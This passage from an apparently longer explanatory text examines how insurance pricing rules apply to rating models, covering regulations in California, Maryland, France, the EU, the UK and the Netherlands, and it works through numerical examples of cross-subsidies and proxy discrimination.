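Here Rᵢ is the multiplier for category i of the factor, R is the average multiplier, Eᵢ is the category's share of exposure and B is the base rate. The weight measures how far the factor moves a customer's premium on average. Suppose the base rate is $1,000. Drivers with a clean record make up 80% of exposure and have a multiplier of 0.90, and the rest have a multiplier of 1.40. The safety record then has a weight of (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) × $1,000 = $160. Suppose also that mileage has a weight of $120 and experience has a weight of $100.

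Now the insurer adds an approved optional factor that splits customers into two equal groups, with multipliers of 0.75 and 1.25. Its weight is $250, but it must rank below experience. The insurer can shrink both multipliers towards the average with the formula

new multiplier = (old multiplier − average) × correction factor + average.

A correction factor just under 0.4 reduces the weight to just under $100 and brings the multipliers to about 1.10 and 0.90. An otherwise average customer pays $1,100 instead of $1,250 in the higher-risk group, and $900 instead of $750 in the lower-risk group.

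The regulation lets the insurer raise the weights of the mandatory factors instead. To keep the optional factor at $250, the insurer would have to raise the three mandatory factors to just above $250. The multiplier for a poor safety record would rise from 1.40 to about 1.63, so these drivers would pay around $230 more than the claims data supported. Such a rule can therefore make some high risks pay more than their expected cost.

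Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) reports that in September Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed banning the use of marital status, an optional factor approved since 1996. Lara argued that prices should depend on how people drive and not on personal circumstances unrelated to their driving. But an optional factor must already have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, so his argument is stronger as a claim that marital status doesn't cause losses than as a claim that it doesn't predict them. If the ban takes effect, married and single drivers who are otherwise alike will pay the same, and whichever group has fewer claims will subsidize the other.

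US insurers use credit history in pricing because it predicts claims, but several states restrict its use. The Miami Herald reports that California and Massachusetts ban it in home and motor insurance. Washington State's insurance commissioner ordered a three-year ban in 2022, but the order did not stand, according to the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

The Maryland General Assembly's *§27–501* bans home insurers from using credit history and limits how motor insurers use it. Motor insurers may use it only to price a new policy, with a discount or surcharge of up to 40%, and may not consider anything more than five years old. A motor policy that would cost $1,000 without credit history can therefore cost between $600 and $1,400, so the highest price is 2.33 times the lowest. The Code of Maryland Regulations' *Section 31.15.11.09* treats a group of affiliated insurers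 as a single company when applying the 40% limit, which stops the group from exceeding it by sending people with poor credit to a more expensive subsidiary.

After the first year, credit can only lower the price. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Use of Credit History for Auto Insurance* explains that an insurer may not raise a renewal premium when a customer's credit gets worse, but must check every two years whether it has improved. As with the French bonus-malus, average premiums fall over time, and the insurer has to raise its base rate to make up the difference.

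### Forgetting past illness

French law makes insurers ignore some past illnesses. Under article L1141-5 of the public health code, insurers may no longer collect information about cancer or hepatitis C five years after treatment ends, according to a leaflet from AFA (2022), a French patients' association. The Institut national du cancer, France's national cancer agency, adds that cancer patients must have had no relapse. If a customer mentions the illness anyway, the insurer may not add a surcharge or exclude any cover because of it, according to a guide from the bank BRED (2023). The customer must still declare any current disability, even one that the cancer caused.

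The rule matters most for people who need life or disability cover to get a loan. Since 2022, French insurers have also had to drop the whole medical questionnaire for loans under €200,000 that end before the borrower turns 60. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that these limits no longer fit the property market.

The EU rule is weaker. Article 14(4) of Directive 2023/2225 requires member states to set a period after which insurers may not use data about past cancer for insurance linked to a consumer loan. *The right to be forgotten*, by the Polish insurers' association PIU, gives the maximum period as 15 years from the end of treatment and says the rule applies from 20 November 2026. The European Parliament had asked for 10 years, or five for people diagnosed before they turned 18, according to UODO, Poland's data protection authority.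 Some countries already had stricter rules, such as Belgium, whose 2019 law set a 10-year limit for mortgages and business loans, with shorter periods for certain cancers (Ending Discrimination Against Cancer Survivors, *Overview of Legislation at the National Level*). The European Commission had also planned a voluntary code of conduct by 2023, but it did not appear on time (EU Reporter, 2026).

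A forgetting rule puts cancer survivors who are past a time limit in the same price class as people who never had cancer. If these survivors make up 2% of applicants and their expected cost is 50% higher than everyone else's, the common premium is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 1.01 times the expected cost of a person without a history of cancer. Everyone then pays 1% more than that cost, whereas survivors would otherwise pay 50% more. With a shorter time limit, more survivors benefit and their remaining risk is likely to be higher, so others pay more.

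### Cover for people whom insurers refuse

A price limit does not help a customer whom no insurer will accept. In the UK, Flood Re has addressed this problem for home insurance since April 2016. An insurer sells the household an ordinary policy and can pass the flood risk to Flood Re for a fixed price. That price depends on the home's council tax band, a rough measure of its value, and not on its flood risk. Flood Re covers the flood claims. A levy on home insurers makes up its losses, so households at low risk of flooding contribute through their premiums.

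Suppose floods are expected to cost £900 a year at one house, and Flood Re charges the insurer £200 to take on that risk. The insurer may legally charge the household £900, but a competitor could offer the same cover for little more than £200. The scheme excludes homes built since January 2009 to avoid encouraging building on flood plains. Flood Re is due to close in 2039, after which prices should again reflect flood risk.

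French motorists must have liability insurance, but an insurer may refuse to sell it to them. A motorist who is refused can choose an insurer and apply to the Bureau central de tarification, a public body that sets the premium at which that insurer must cover them. The bureau guarantees cover but not a low price. If it sets the premium below the expected cost, the insurer has to absorb the loss or recover it from other customers. Belgium has a similar bureau.

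### Duties to justify price differences

Belgium's insurance law of April 2014 lets insurers divide customers into groups, but for many consumer policies they must justify the division objectively. The differences in treatment must serve a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. This duty applies to the decision to accept a customer, the price and the extent of cover. Insurers must also publish the criteria they use.

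Showing that a rating factor is necessary is harder than showing that it correlates with claims. If declared mileage predicts claims as well as tracking a customer's location does, an insurer would struggle to show that it needs the tracking. The duty to show necessity does not cap any premium. It changes the tariff only when an insurer drops a factor it cannot justify, and the groups the factor separated then pay the same price.

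Maryland puts the burden of proof on the insurer in disputes over refused or cancelled policies, though it accepts some reasons without statistics, such as three or more moving violations within two years. Boonen and colleagues note that insurers in New South Wales may price by disability only if they have reliable actuarial or statistical data. That test is easier to meet than the Belgian one, because an insurer can pass it even if a less intrusive factor would work.

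### Charges that have nothing to do with risk

Some insurers attract new customers with low prices and then raise the premium at each renewal, because they expect many people not to shop around. This is called price walking. It is a form of price optimization, in which the insurer uses a customer's expected reaction to a price to decide what to charge.

Since January 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has barred insurers from quoting renewing home and motor customers a higher price than they would charge an equivalent new customer. Ireland's central bank introduced a narrower rule in July 2022. Irish insurers can still give discounts to new customers, but they may not charge more at later renewals than they would charge an equivalent customer at the first renewal.

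Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of new and long-standing customers with the same expected cost, and charges new customers €280 and long-standing customers €400. To collect the same total under the UK rule, it would have to charge everyone €340. New customers would pay €60 more and long-standing customers €60 less. No money would move from low to high risks, because the two groups have the same risk.

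In 2023, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors in the EU, issued a statement on differential pricing. EIOPA considers it unfair to customers to raise premiums repeatedly at renewal when the increases reflect neither risk nor the cost of service, and the statement sets out what supervisors should expect of insurers. Unlike the British and Irish rules, the statement does not itself ban the practice.

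In the US, Maryland banned price optimization in all property and casualty insurance in October 2014, and 17 other states followed, according to Boonen and colleagues. In September 2026 the Texas Department of Insurance reminded insurers that Texas law also forbids the practice. The average home premium in Texas had risen 79% in six years, according to the governor's announcement, carried by the Waco Tribune-Herald, but that figure does not isolate the effect of price optimization.

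### Insurers' objections

Insurers warn that they may stop offering cover if they cannot charge what it costs them. In the three-group example, the insurer breaks even overall but loses $3,200 on each of its oldest customers, so it would do better without them. Lawmakers therefore often combine a price limit with a duty to accept customers. California does this for good drivers. In Maryland, a motor insurer may not refuse an applicant because of credit history, though a group of affiliated insurers complies if one of them accepts the applicant.

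A duty to accept applicants leaves some insurers with more high-risk customers than others. Under community rating, a risk equalization scheme can correct this by moving money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones. Boonen and colleagues warn that uniform premiums in Ireland may not be fair across the market if the country's equalization scheme is ineffective.

The industry has asked for longer periods and clearer wording in forgetting rules. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, said that inconsistencies in a draft of the EU rule could create legal uncertainty. Campaigners for a five-year limit reply in Medical Xpress (2024) that the French rule had caused insurers no significant harm after more than eight years. This claim comes from one side of the dispute, but it is plausible if few applicants are survivors and their remaining risk is moderate.

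A second objection is that limits on prices weaken the incentive to reduce risk. The objection is weak for age or past cancer, which nobody can change, but stronger for driving. A French driver whose coefficient is at the 0.50 floor earns no further discount, and one who has been there for at least three years pays nothing extra after a first accident. But a driver at the 3.50 ceiling can cut the premium by more than two thirds with two claim-free years. The French government also defended the clause because drivers can take their coefficient to a new insurer, which makes prices easier to compare.

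### Which rules are harder to apply to machine learning

Rules about which data an insurer may use in a model apply to boosted trees and neural networks just as they apply to a GLM. If an insurer may not use a past cancer diagnosis, it must remove that field before fitting any model. A flexible model may still recover some of the missing information from other fields, as a later section explains.

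Limits on final prices are also fairly easy to enforce, because the insurer can apply them after the model has made its predictions. In the French system, the insurer can fit

log E[Y | X] = log(coefficient) + f(X),

where f is a GLM formula or a set of boosted trees, and the coefficient is fixed by law. Omitting the coefficient from the fit and multiplying by it afterwards would count the same differences twice. For example, if rural drivers have fewer claims, the model would already give them a low price, and their low coefficients would reduce it again.

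After applying a three-to-one cap, an insurer can restore balance by multiplying all premiums by a common factor, which keeps the cap intact. Local regression or isotonic recalibration could break the cap, and either could also cancel a deliberate subsidy.

Rules that assume each factor has a separate effect are much harder to apply when the effect of one factor depends on another. In the four-cell portfolio, a model that predicts the true frequencies charges young drivers three times as much as old drivers in the city, but the same as old drivers in the country. It therefore has no single multiplier for being young, which California's weight formula requires. The multiplicative GLM fits the formula because it uses a multiplier of 2 everywhere, although this is too low in the city and too high in the country.

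California also requires insurers to derive the initial multipliers one factor at a time. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.7*, they start with the three mandatory factors in order and remove the effects of earlier factors before analysing the next. The California Department of Insurance's *Information Related to Class Plan Development* still described this procedure in June 2026. Boosted trees normally choose among all factors at every step. An insurer could fit the trees to one factor at a time, but would then lose the ability to model combinations of factors, which is a main reason for using boosted trees.

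There are other ways to measure a factor's influence. *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors* (Hunstad, 1995) compared two methods for California and found no large difference in their overall impact on the market. A regulator could also compare each customer's premium from a model that includes the factor with the premium from the same model refitted without it. This comparison works for any kind of model. California would have to change its regulation before insurers could rely on such a measure.

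Maryland requires insurers to quote the credit-related part of a premium, which causes a similar difficulty. In a multiplicative GLM, a given credit class adds the same percentage to every customer's premium. In a boosted model, it may add 10% for one customer and 50% for another. The insurer can recalculate each premium with a neutral credit record and limit the difference to 40%, but the result depends on which record it chooses as neutral.

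The wording of a rule against charges unrelated to risk affects how easily an auditor can check compliance. An auditor can test the UK rule on any model by requesting two quotes for the same person, one as a new customer and one at renewal. A ban on using factors unrelated to risk is harder to check because someone must establish why the model charges what it does. For example, a customer's chosen payment method may predict both accidents and willingness to accept a higher price. In a GLM fitted only to claims, an auditor can compare the multiplier for payment method directly with the claims data. In a boosted model, the effect of payment method may depend on dozens of other factors, so the insurer would need separate models of cost and customer behaviour to show whether it is charging for accident risk or for willingness to accept a higher price.

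## What happens to the pool when prices become finer or coarser?

Critics of personalised pricing expect finer prices to make insurance unaffordable for high-risk customers, or insurers to refuse to cover them. *Big data and AI in insurances* (2020), by the European consumers' federation BEUC, asked policymakers to prevent "new forms of financial exclusion". Critics of pricing restrictions, by contrast, expect coarser prices to drive away low-risk customers until only those who are expensive to insure remain.

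Yearly measurements from the Netherlands give limited support to the first prediction. Price differences have widened in most kinds of insurance since 2017, but refusals have risen in only some. Evidence on the second prediction comes mainly from economic models, and the outcome depends heavily on whether people must buy cover.

### Prices and refusals in the Netherlands

The Dutch Association of Insurers began tracking price differences in 2017 because of concern about big data. *Solidariteitsmonitor* (Hoen and Schaffers, 2025) reports the results for every year up to 2025. The research firm MoneyView calculates what insurers would charge fictional customers who differ in age, address, home and other features. The 2025 round covered 93,657 customer profiles and about 3.9 million premiums. Many profiles are extreme cases, such as drivers aged 18 or 85, because these people are the most likely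 to become uninsurable. The averages therefore do not describe typical customers.

The main measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of premiums divided by their average. If half the customers pay €300 and half pay €500, the coefficient is 100/400 = 0.25. Raising every premium by the same percentage does not change it. Its average across all the kinds of insurance was 0.69 in 2017, peaked at 0.85 in 2022 and fell back to 0.73 in 2025.

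| Insurance, and what varies between profiles | Spread, 2017 | Spread, 2025 | Refused, 2017 | Refused, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor liability, driver | 0.80 | 0.82 | 23% | 5% |
| Motor liability, address only | 0.26 | 0.29 | 5% | 0% |
| Home contents, household | 0.35 | 0.46 | 7% | 6% |
| Buildings, household | 0.23 | 0.26 | 2% | 6% |
| Buildings, type of house | 1.05 | 0.80 | 40% | 46% |
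| Buildings, address only | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1% | 10% |
| Personal liability | 0.26 | 0.31 | 11% | 2% |
| Term life with level cover, person | 1.68 | 1.94 | 44% | 41% |

Between 2017 and 2025, motor insurance became easier to get but more expensive. The highest refusal rate for any driver profile fell from 56% to 20%, while average premiums for the profiles rose 15% more than inflation. In 2017, the cheapest policy available to the most expensive profile cost 19 times as much as the cheapest one available to the least expensive profile. By 2025, it cost 25 times as much.

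Fewer refusals may have widened the measured spread. If an insurer that used to refuse an 18-year-old starts quoting €3,000, refusals fall and the spread rises, even though the driver has gained an option. A rising spread is therefore weak evidence of exclusion unless refusals rise too.

In buildings insurance, refusals rose. The worst-placed address was refused for 8% of policies in 2017 and 49% in 2025. Many of these refusals depend on postcode, and some come from regional insurers that do not sell in the area, so the owner of an address refused for half the policies may still be able to find cover. In term life insurance, which pays out if someone dies within a set period, some profiles have been refused everywhere in every year since 2017. Insurers mostly cite the customer's age or the amount of cover requested, and these reasons have hardly changed.

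Hoen and Schaffers attribute most of the rise in the overall figure after 2019 to competition in life insurance, where new companies cut prices, but their own numbers fit this explanation badly. The average life premium in the personal profiles rose by around a quarter when MoneyView added the newcomers' products in 2020, and fell sharply when it dropped some of these products in 2023. The choice of products does seem to explain the jump in the spread, but these products were expensive for the profiles.

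The monitor also separates price differences among one insurer's customers from differences between insurers' average prices. Growing differences within insurers could mean less solidarity, while growing differences between insurers point to competition. In non-life insurance, differences within insurers have grown slightly since 2017 and differences between insurers have shrunk. This is weak evidence for the critics' prediction, but the monitor cannot show whether better data, better models or something else caused the change.

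### What regulators and actuaries report

Other bodies have raised this concern more often than they have measured it. EIOPA warns that people with higher risks may face higher premiums, refusals or exclusions from cover as insurers gain access to more personal data. Insurance Europe (2025) acknowledges that some high-risk people might become unable to afford insurance, but maintains that pooling remains central to the business. Van Beusekom (2026) is a board member of the AFM, the Dutch regulator of financial conduct. His *Speech van Hanzo van Beusekom* gives a hypothetical example of a health premium that rises by €12 in a month because the customer has exercised less and gone to bed late.

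Regulators have more evidence about prices that depend on loyalty. In a 2021 EIOPA survey, 59% of national regulators in the EU saw signs of price optimisation in motor insurance and 29% in household insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *European regulators watch price walking tactics in auto household suspect discrimination*. The AFM found that half of Dutch insurers charge loyal customers more than new ones. Sneller (2025) cites this finding in the parliamentary questions *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* and notes that loyal customers who pay more tend to have lower incomes. These price differences reflect profit margins, so they can grow even if insurers learn nothing new about anyone's risk. The Dutch monitor probably misses most of them because it uses prices offered to new customers.

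The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), Britain's professional body for actuaries, expects people with the highest risks to pay more as models improve. In evidence to the House of Lords, IFoA (2026) cites research by the charity Fair4All Finance, which found that 24% of people in financially vulnerable circumstances have no insurance or protection product, against 16% nationally. Among financially vulnerable people, 30% have contents insurance, against 46% of all adults. These figures do not show that finer pricing caused the gaps, since people short of money may go without insurance at any price. The IFoA would rather help specific groups through schemes such as Flood Re than limit risk-based pricing across the market.

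### Why insurers adopt a better classifier

An insurer may need a better pricing model even if customers as a whole gain nothing from it. Suppose two insurers share a market of 1,000 low-risk customers, who cost €100 each, and 1,000 high-risk customers, who cost €300 each. Everyone must buy cover and chooses the cheaper offer. At first neither insurer can tell the groups apart, so both charge €210. Insurer A can then buy a classifier for €5,000 a year.

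| | Low-risk price | High-risk price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the classifier | €210 | €210 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Only A has it | €200 | €210 | €95,000 | −€90,000 |
| Both have it | €110 | €310 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

If only A buys the classifier, A offers low-risk customers €200 and quotes high-risk customers more than €210. B suffers adverse selection because it is left with every high-risk customer, so it has to buy the classifier too. Competition then brings both prices down to cost plus €10, and each insurer ends up €5,000 worse off than at the start. The average price is still €210, but low-risk customers each pay €100 less and high-risk customers each pay €100 more.

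A simulated contest on two sets of French motor policies gives an idea of how large the advantage might be. One insurer priced with a GLM and the other with boosted trees. Both used the same data and quoted the same average premium, and every customer took the cheaper offer. On the first set, which covered third-party liability, the boosted-tree insurer collected a median of about €2.7 million in premiums and the GLM insurer about €2.1 million when both modelled claim frequency and severity separately. Their claims were similar, so the boosted-tree insurer paid out roughly 22% less per euro of premium. When both modelled total claims cost directly instead, the boosted-tree insurer won less business but still had lower claims relative to premiums.

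The second set, of comprehensive policies, showed no clear advantage. The GLM collected about €830,000 and paid €900,000 in claims, and the boosted trees collected €760,000 and paid €790,000. Both lost money because customers choose whichever insurer underestimates their costs, which economists call the winner's curse. A better model reduces such losses, but a price based on correct average costs can still be too low for the customers who accept it.

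The simulation leaves out expenses, loyalty and claims above €10,000. Real customers do not always pick the lowest price, so an insurer with an inferior model would lose low risks more slowly than in the simulation.

### Unequal information in Italian motor insurance

The Italian market shows a similar sorting of customers. In *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (2026), Cosconati, Xin and colleagues studied 124,428 liability policies sold to new customers in the province of Rome between 2013 and 2021. Cosconati works for Italy's insurance supervisor and central bank, and Xin works for Caltech, whose Linde Institute funded the research. Liability cover is compulsory in Italy, and insurers may not refuse anyone.

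The data include drivers' records even after they change insurer, so the researchers could estimate each driver's risk from several years of claims and check how closely each insurer's premiums matched it. Insurers differed a lot, with one accident in the previous five years adding €74 to the premium at one company and €181 at another.

The researchers then built a model of the market. Each insurer j receives a private estimate of a driver's true expected cost θ, equal to θ plus a random error with standard deviation σⱼ. It charges

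price = αⱼ + βⱼ × (expected cost, given the estimate and given that the driver chooses insurer j).

The second condition corrects for the winner's curse. The error was about 55% larger at the least precise insurer than at the most precise one. Less precise insurers attracted riskier drivers, with a correlation of 0.78 between σⱼ and the average risk of an insurer's customers. They survived partly because serving customers cost them less.

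Cosconati and colleagues used the model to predict what would happen if all insurers had equally good information. In one scenario, a central bureau combines every insurer's estimates and shares the result with all insurers. In another, insurers know each driver's true risk. In a third, inspired by privacy rules, every insurer's estimates are as imprecise as those of the worst insurer today. The last two columns show the yearly change in consumer surplus, which is the value customers place on an insurer's service minus the price they pay.

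| Scenario | Average premium | Lower-risk half of drivers | Higher-risk half of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current market | €461 | – | – |
| Central bureau | €362 | +€374 | −€203 |
| True risk known | €343 | +€631 | −€447 |
| All equally imprecise | €442 | −€3 | +€42 |

The average premium falls in all three scenarios, even when insurers know less. An insurer can charge more when it has better information than its rivals, but not when all insurers have the same information. Precision mainly affects who benefits. Finer information shifts money from high-risk customers to low-risk customers. With coarser information, high-risk customers gain a little and low-risk customers lose almost nothing, because stronger competition offsets most of the extra subsidy they pay.

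The study's main result is that the bureau would raise consumer surplus by 15.7%. The euro amounts are more informative than the percentage, because everyone has to buy insurance and the model's zero point for surplus is arbitrary. But some of these amounts are hard to take literally. Low-risk drivers gain €631 when insurers know their true risk, which is more than today's average premium, so the model may be setting some prices implausibly low. The model also covers only new customers, to whom insurers offer low prices because they expect to profit from them later.

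Finer information also saves some real resources here, unlike in the two-insurer example. Under the bureau, insurers that handle claims efficiently attract more of the high-risk drivers, who make more claims, so the average cost per policy falls by €12. But the higher-risk half would still be about €200 a year worse off. No one leaves the pool in this model because insurance is compulsory. In a voluntary market, some higher-risk drivers might go without cover.

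### When low risks can leave

Whether coarse prices drive low-risk people out of the pool depends on how much people will pay above their own expected cost. Suppose three groups of 1,000 people have expected costs of €100, €200 and €300 per person, and the law requires one price for all. The price starts at the average, €200. If people with lower expected costs leave, it rises to the average for those who remain.

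| Most that people will pay | Who stays | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above their own expected cost | High risks only | €300 |
| 50% above | Middle and high risks | €250 |
| 100% above | Everyone | €200 |
| Any amount, because cover is compulsory | Everyone | €200 |

In the first row, the rule fails completely. High risks pay as much as they would without it, and 2,000 people lose their insurance. In the third row, the rule works as intended without compulsion. A milder rule could also work in the first row. If the three groups paid €120, €220 and €260, premiums would still cover the claims and nobody would leave.

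The Italian scenario with imprecise insurers cannot test this prediction, because no driver in the model can leave. A direct test needs a voluntary market where a law forces coarser prices and a similar market the law does not affect. The US limits on health premiums in 2014 took effect alongside subsidies and a penalty for going without cover, so a simple comparison of enrolment before and after could not separate the effects of the three changes. The EU ban on sex-based prices applies to both compulsory motor insurance and voluntary life insurance. If compulsion matters as much as the example suggests, the ban should have caused more women, who tend to live longer, to give up life insurance than motor insurance.

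Pricing restrictions can also drive out insurers. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* modelled stricter limits on how far insurers may change premiums over time in the US market for long-term care insurance, which pays for help in old age. The limits did little for customers, reduced profits and left the market more concentrated, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Investigators from University of Wisconsin Madison Release New Data on Insurance*. Because these limits don't apply to price differences between customers, the result is weak evidence about community rating.

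### Who gains from restrictions on pricing

Rules that equalize prices can make profit margins less equal. In an earlier example, young men cost the insurer €260 a year and young women €180. If there are equal numbers of each and both pay the average, €220, the insurer makes €40 on each woman and loses €40 on each man. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) models customers' reactions to prices as well as their expected claims, and finds that equalizing prices for men and women widened the difference in margins in two French motor data sets.

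A ban on sex-based prices, like a price cap, therefore gives the insurer a reason to avoid some customers. The insurer in the example would want to advertise to young women and could try to discourage young men through poor service or unattractive cover.

The effect of a ban on price optimisation depends on competition. Slides from the All Actuaries Summit (2024) describe a model of 100,000 French policies that uses GLMs and boosted trees to predict claims and simulates customer behaviour based on earlier research on demand. With a single insurer, the ban reduced both profit and consumer welfare, possibly because the insurer lost some price-sensitive customers when it could no longer offer them discounts. When competition was assumed, the ban could make both men and women better off.

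The same slides report that a loss of only 0.5% in predictive accuracy can reduce profit and consumer welfare by 5%. This result may not hold generally, because the customers are simulated and a different assumption about how readily they switch could give a much smaller figure. The 2026 paper likewise concludes that the effects of these bans depend critically on the market.

*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) presents a more favorable view of regulation. It simulates competing US health insurers and a regulator that learns its policy by trial and error. The best policy raised total welfare by about 11% compared with unregulated competition. However, part of the gain came from higher profits, which the paper attributes to a kind of tacit cooperation between firms. A welfare gain from weaker competition may do little for customers.

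### Separating machine learning from new data

Insurers often adopt new models and new data at about the same time, so a change in prices after the switch could come from either. The Italian study does not separate the two, because its measure of precision combines the data an insurer collects, its algorithm and what its sales agents know about their customers. The French simulation isolates the algorithm's effect, because both insurers use the same data, but it does not measure what happened to high risks in a real market.

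To separate the two effects, an insurer would have to price the same customers four times: with the old model and old data, with only the model changed, with only the data changed, and with both changed. The four-cell portfolio shows why all four sets of prices are necessary. Suppose the insurer used to record only age and now also records region. The table gives the price for young urban drivers, in claims per year, if the GLM has no term for the combination of age and region and the boosted trees fit the true frequencies.

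| | Age only | Age and region |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| Boosted trees | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When age is the only rating factor, switching from the GLM to boosted trees doesn't change the price, because no model can distinguish drivers whose recorded features are identical. Adding region raises the price by a third under the GLM and by half under boosted trees. The difference between these increases requires both the new data and the new model, so it makes no sense to attribute it to either alone.

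The data an insurer records limit how far autocalibrated prices can differ. A better algorithm moves prices closer to that limit, while new information, such as driving data from a sensor in the car, raises it. Insurers that have used the same few rating factors for years may therefore see only modest changes from boosted trees alone.

In a real market, researchers would need to know when each insurer changed its model or added a data source. They could then compare quotes for the same customer profiles before and after each change, using insurers that changed nothing as a control group. The Dutch monitor has suitable quotes for every year from 2017 to 2025, but it does not record when insurers made these changes, and future rounds will take place only every two years.

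## How can a tariff discriminate on a characteristic it never uses?

Even after an insurer deletes ethnicity from its data, its prices can still depend on ethnicity, because the remaining features may reveal it. In some places, only members of one ethnic group speak a certain language. If that group claims more often than others, a model that uses native language will set higher prices for speakers of that language, even if language itself has hardly any effect on claims. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and a formula for removing the effect from any pricing model.

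### Direct and proxy discrimination

A tariff discriminates directly if it uses a protected characteristic as a rating factor. Proxy discrimination occurs when permitted factors stand in for the protected one, so that part of what a customer pays for a permitted factor is a charge for probably belonging to a certain group. This can happen even if the insurer does not intend it and holds no data on the protected characteristic, because any model that fits claims closely will use the permitted factors in this way.

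Lindholm and colleagues call proxy discrimination "indirect discrimination". Lawyers generally use that term only when the protected group also suffers a systematic disadvantage, so a tariff may discriminate by proxy in the statistical sense without breaking the law.

Dropping every factor that correlates with a protected characteristic would remove some that affect costs themselves. Diabetes, for example, raises anyone's health costs, but it is also more common in some ethnic groups. With the formula, an insurer can keep such factors in the tariff and charge only for their own effect on cost, not for what they reveal about the protected characteristic.

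### Three prices for one customer

Let x stand for a customer's permitted features and d for the protected group. The best-estimate price uses both:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d].

The unawareness price uses only x. It equals an average of the best estimates,

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with features x. These shares are the source of proxy discrimination, since they differ from one x to another. The discrimination-free price replaces them with weights P*(d) that are the same for everyone:

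h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d).

The simplest choice for P*(d) is each group's share of the whole portfolio.

Suppose an insurer uses two rating classes of equal size, x1 and x2, such as two postcode areas. Groups A and B are also equal in size, and group A makes up 20% of x1 and 80% of x2.

| | Class x1 | Class x2 | Ratio of x2 to x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | €200 | €400 | 2 |
| Expected cost, group B | €100 | €200 | 2 |
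| Unawareness price | €120 | €360 | 3 |
| Discrimination-free price | €150 | €300 | 2 |

The unawareness price is 0.2 × €200 + 0.8 × €100 = €120 for x1 and 0.8 × €400 + 0.2 × €200 = €360 for x2. Within either group, customers in x2 cost twice as much as those in x1, but the unawareness price is three times as high. The rest of the difference arises because customers in x2 are more likely to belong to group A, whose members cost more. If both prices gave the two groups equal weight, the price for x2 would be twice the price for x1.

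An insurer can do this with a GLM, boosted trees or a neural network. It fits the model with the protected characteristic included, then predicts each customer's cost once for every group. It averages these predictions using the fixed weights, so the customer's own group doesn't affect the result.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented health portfolio in which women make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. Among both smokers and non-smokers, women claim more often than men. A tariff that omits sex charges smokers for 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers for 0.176, a surcharge of 30%. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184, which reduces the surcharge to 9%.

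The correction can also raise a surcharge. If most smokers were men, a smoker would probably belong to the sex with fewer claims, so the unawareness price would understate the cost of smoking. The formula is the same in both cases and does not favour a group because of past or present injustice.

### Restoring balance

The discrimination-free prices in the two-class example average €225, but expected claims average €240. Removing proxy discrimination has therefore left the insurer €15 short per customer. Let Δ(x) be the cost difference between the groups in class x, €100 in x1 and €200 in x2. When P*(d) is each group's share of the portfolio, the definitions imply that

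shortfall = Cov(P(A | X), Δ(X)).

Group A's share is 30 percentage points below its average in x1 and 30 points above it in x2, so the covariance is (−0.3 × €100 + 0.3 × €200)/2 = €15. The shortfall would disappear if belonging to group A added the same number of euros in both classes. Most tariffs multiply their factors, so total premiums will usually be too low or too high for balance.

Lindholm and colleagues offer three corrections. The insurer can add the same amount to every price, which gives €165 and €315 here, or scale every price by 240/225, which gives €160 and €320. It can also change the weights until the prices balance. A weight of 60% on group A again gives €160 and €320, because A costs exactly twice as much as B in each class. With more than two groups, many sets of weights restore balance, and they pick the set closest to the portfolio's actual shares in Kullback–Leibler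 divergence. The correction may be small. In a simulated health portfolio, raising the weight on women from 45.05% to 45.64% closed a gap of 0.2%.

Even after scaling, the two groups pay different amounts on average.

| Average per customer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | €360 | €120 |
| Unawareness price | €312 | €168 |
| Discrimination-free price, scaled | €288 | €192 |

The gap remains because 80% of group A is in the expensive class. Closing it would require demographic parity, a different standard, which the next section covers.

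The scaled tariff also fails autocalibration, since customers in x1 pay €160 but cost €120 on average. Recalibrating it would bring back the unawareness prices, just as recalibration cancels a deliberate subsidy. The insurer should therefore recalibrate the best estimates before averaging over the groups. A competitor that charges unawareness prices can offer everyone in x1 the same cover for €40 less.

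### Why flexible models infer more

A model can predict costs more accurately by inferring which group each person belongs to. Lindholm and colleagues show that the average squared gap between the unawareness price and the best estimate is E[Var(μ(X, D) | X)], the variation in cost between groups that x leaves unexplained. The gap shrinks as x reveals more about d. If everyone in x2 belonged to group A and everyone in x1 to group B, the unawareness prices would be €400 and €100, the same as the best estimates, so deleting the protected field would change nobody's premium.

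A flexible model has an advantage when a combination of factors reveals the group but no single factor does. In this version of the four-cell portfolio, members of group A make 0.20 claims a year and members of group B make 0.10, whatever their age and region.

| | Share of group A | GLM without an age–region term | Tree that splits on both | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
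| Young, rural | 20% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Old, urban | 20% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Old, rural | 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Half of young drivers and half of urban drivers belong to group A, so neither factor alone helps the GLM predict claims. The tree combines the two factors and charges 50% more in two of the four age-region cells than in the other two, although age and region have no effect on claims in this example. Tariffs with more factors have more such combinations, and one with 50 factors has 1,225 pairs.

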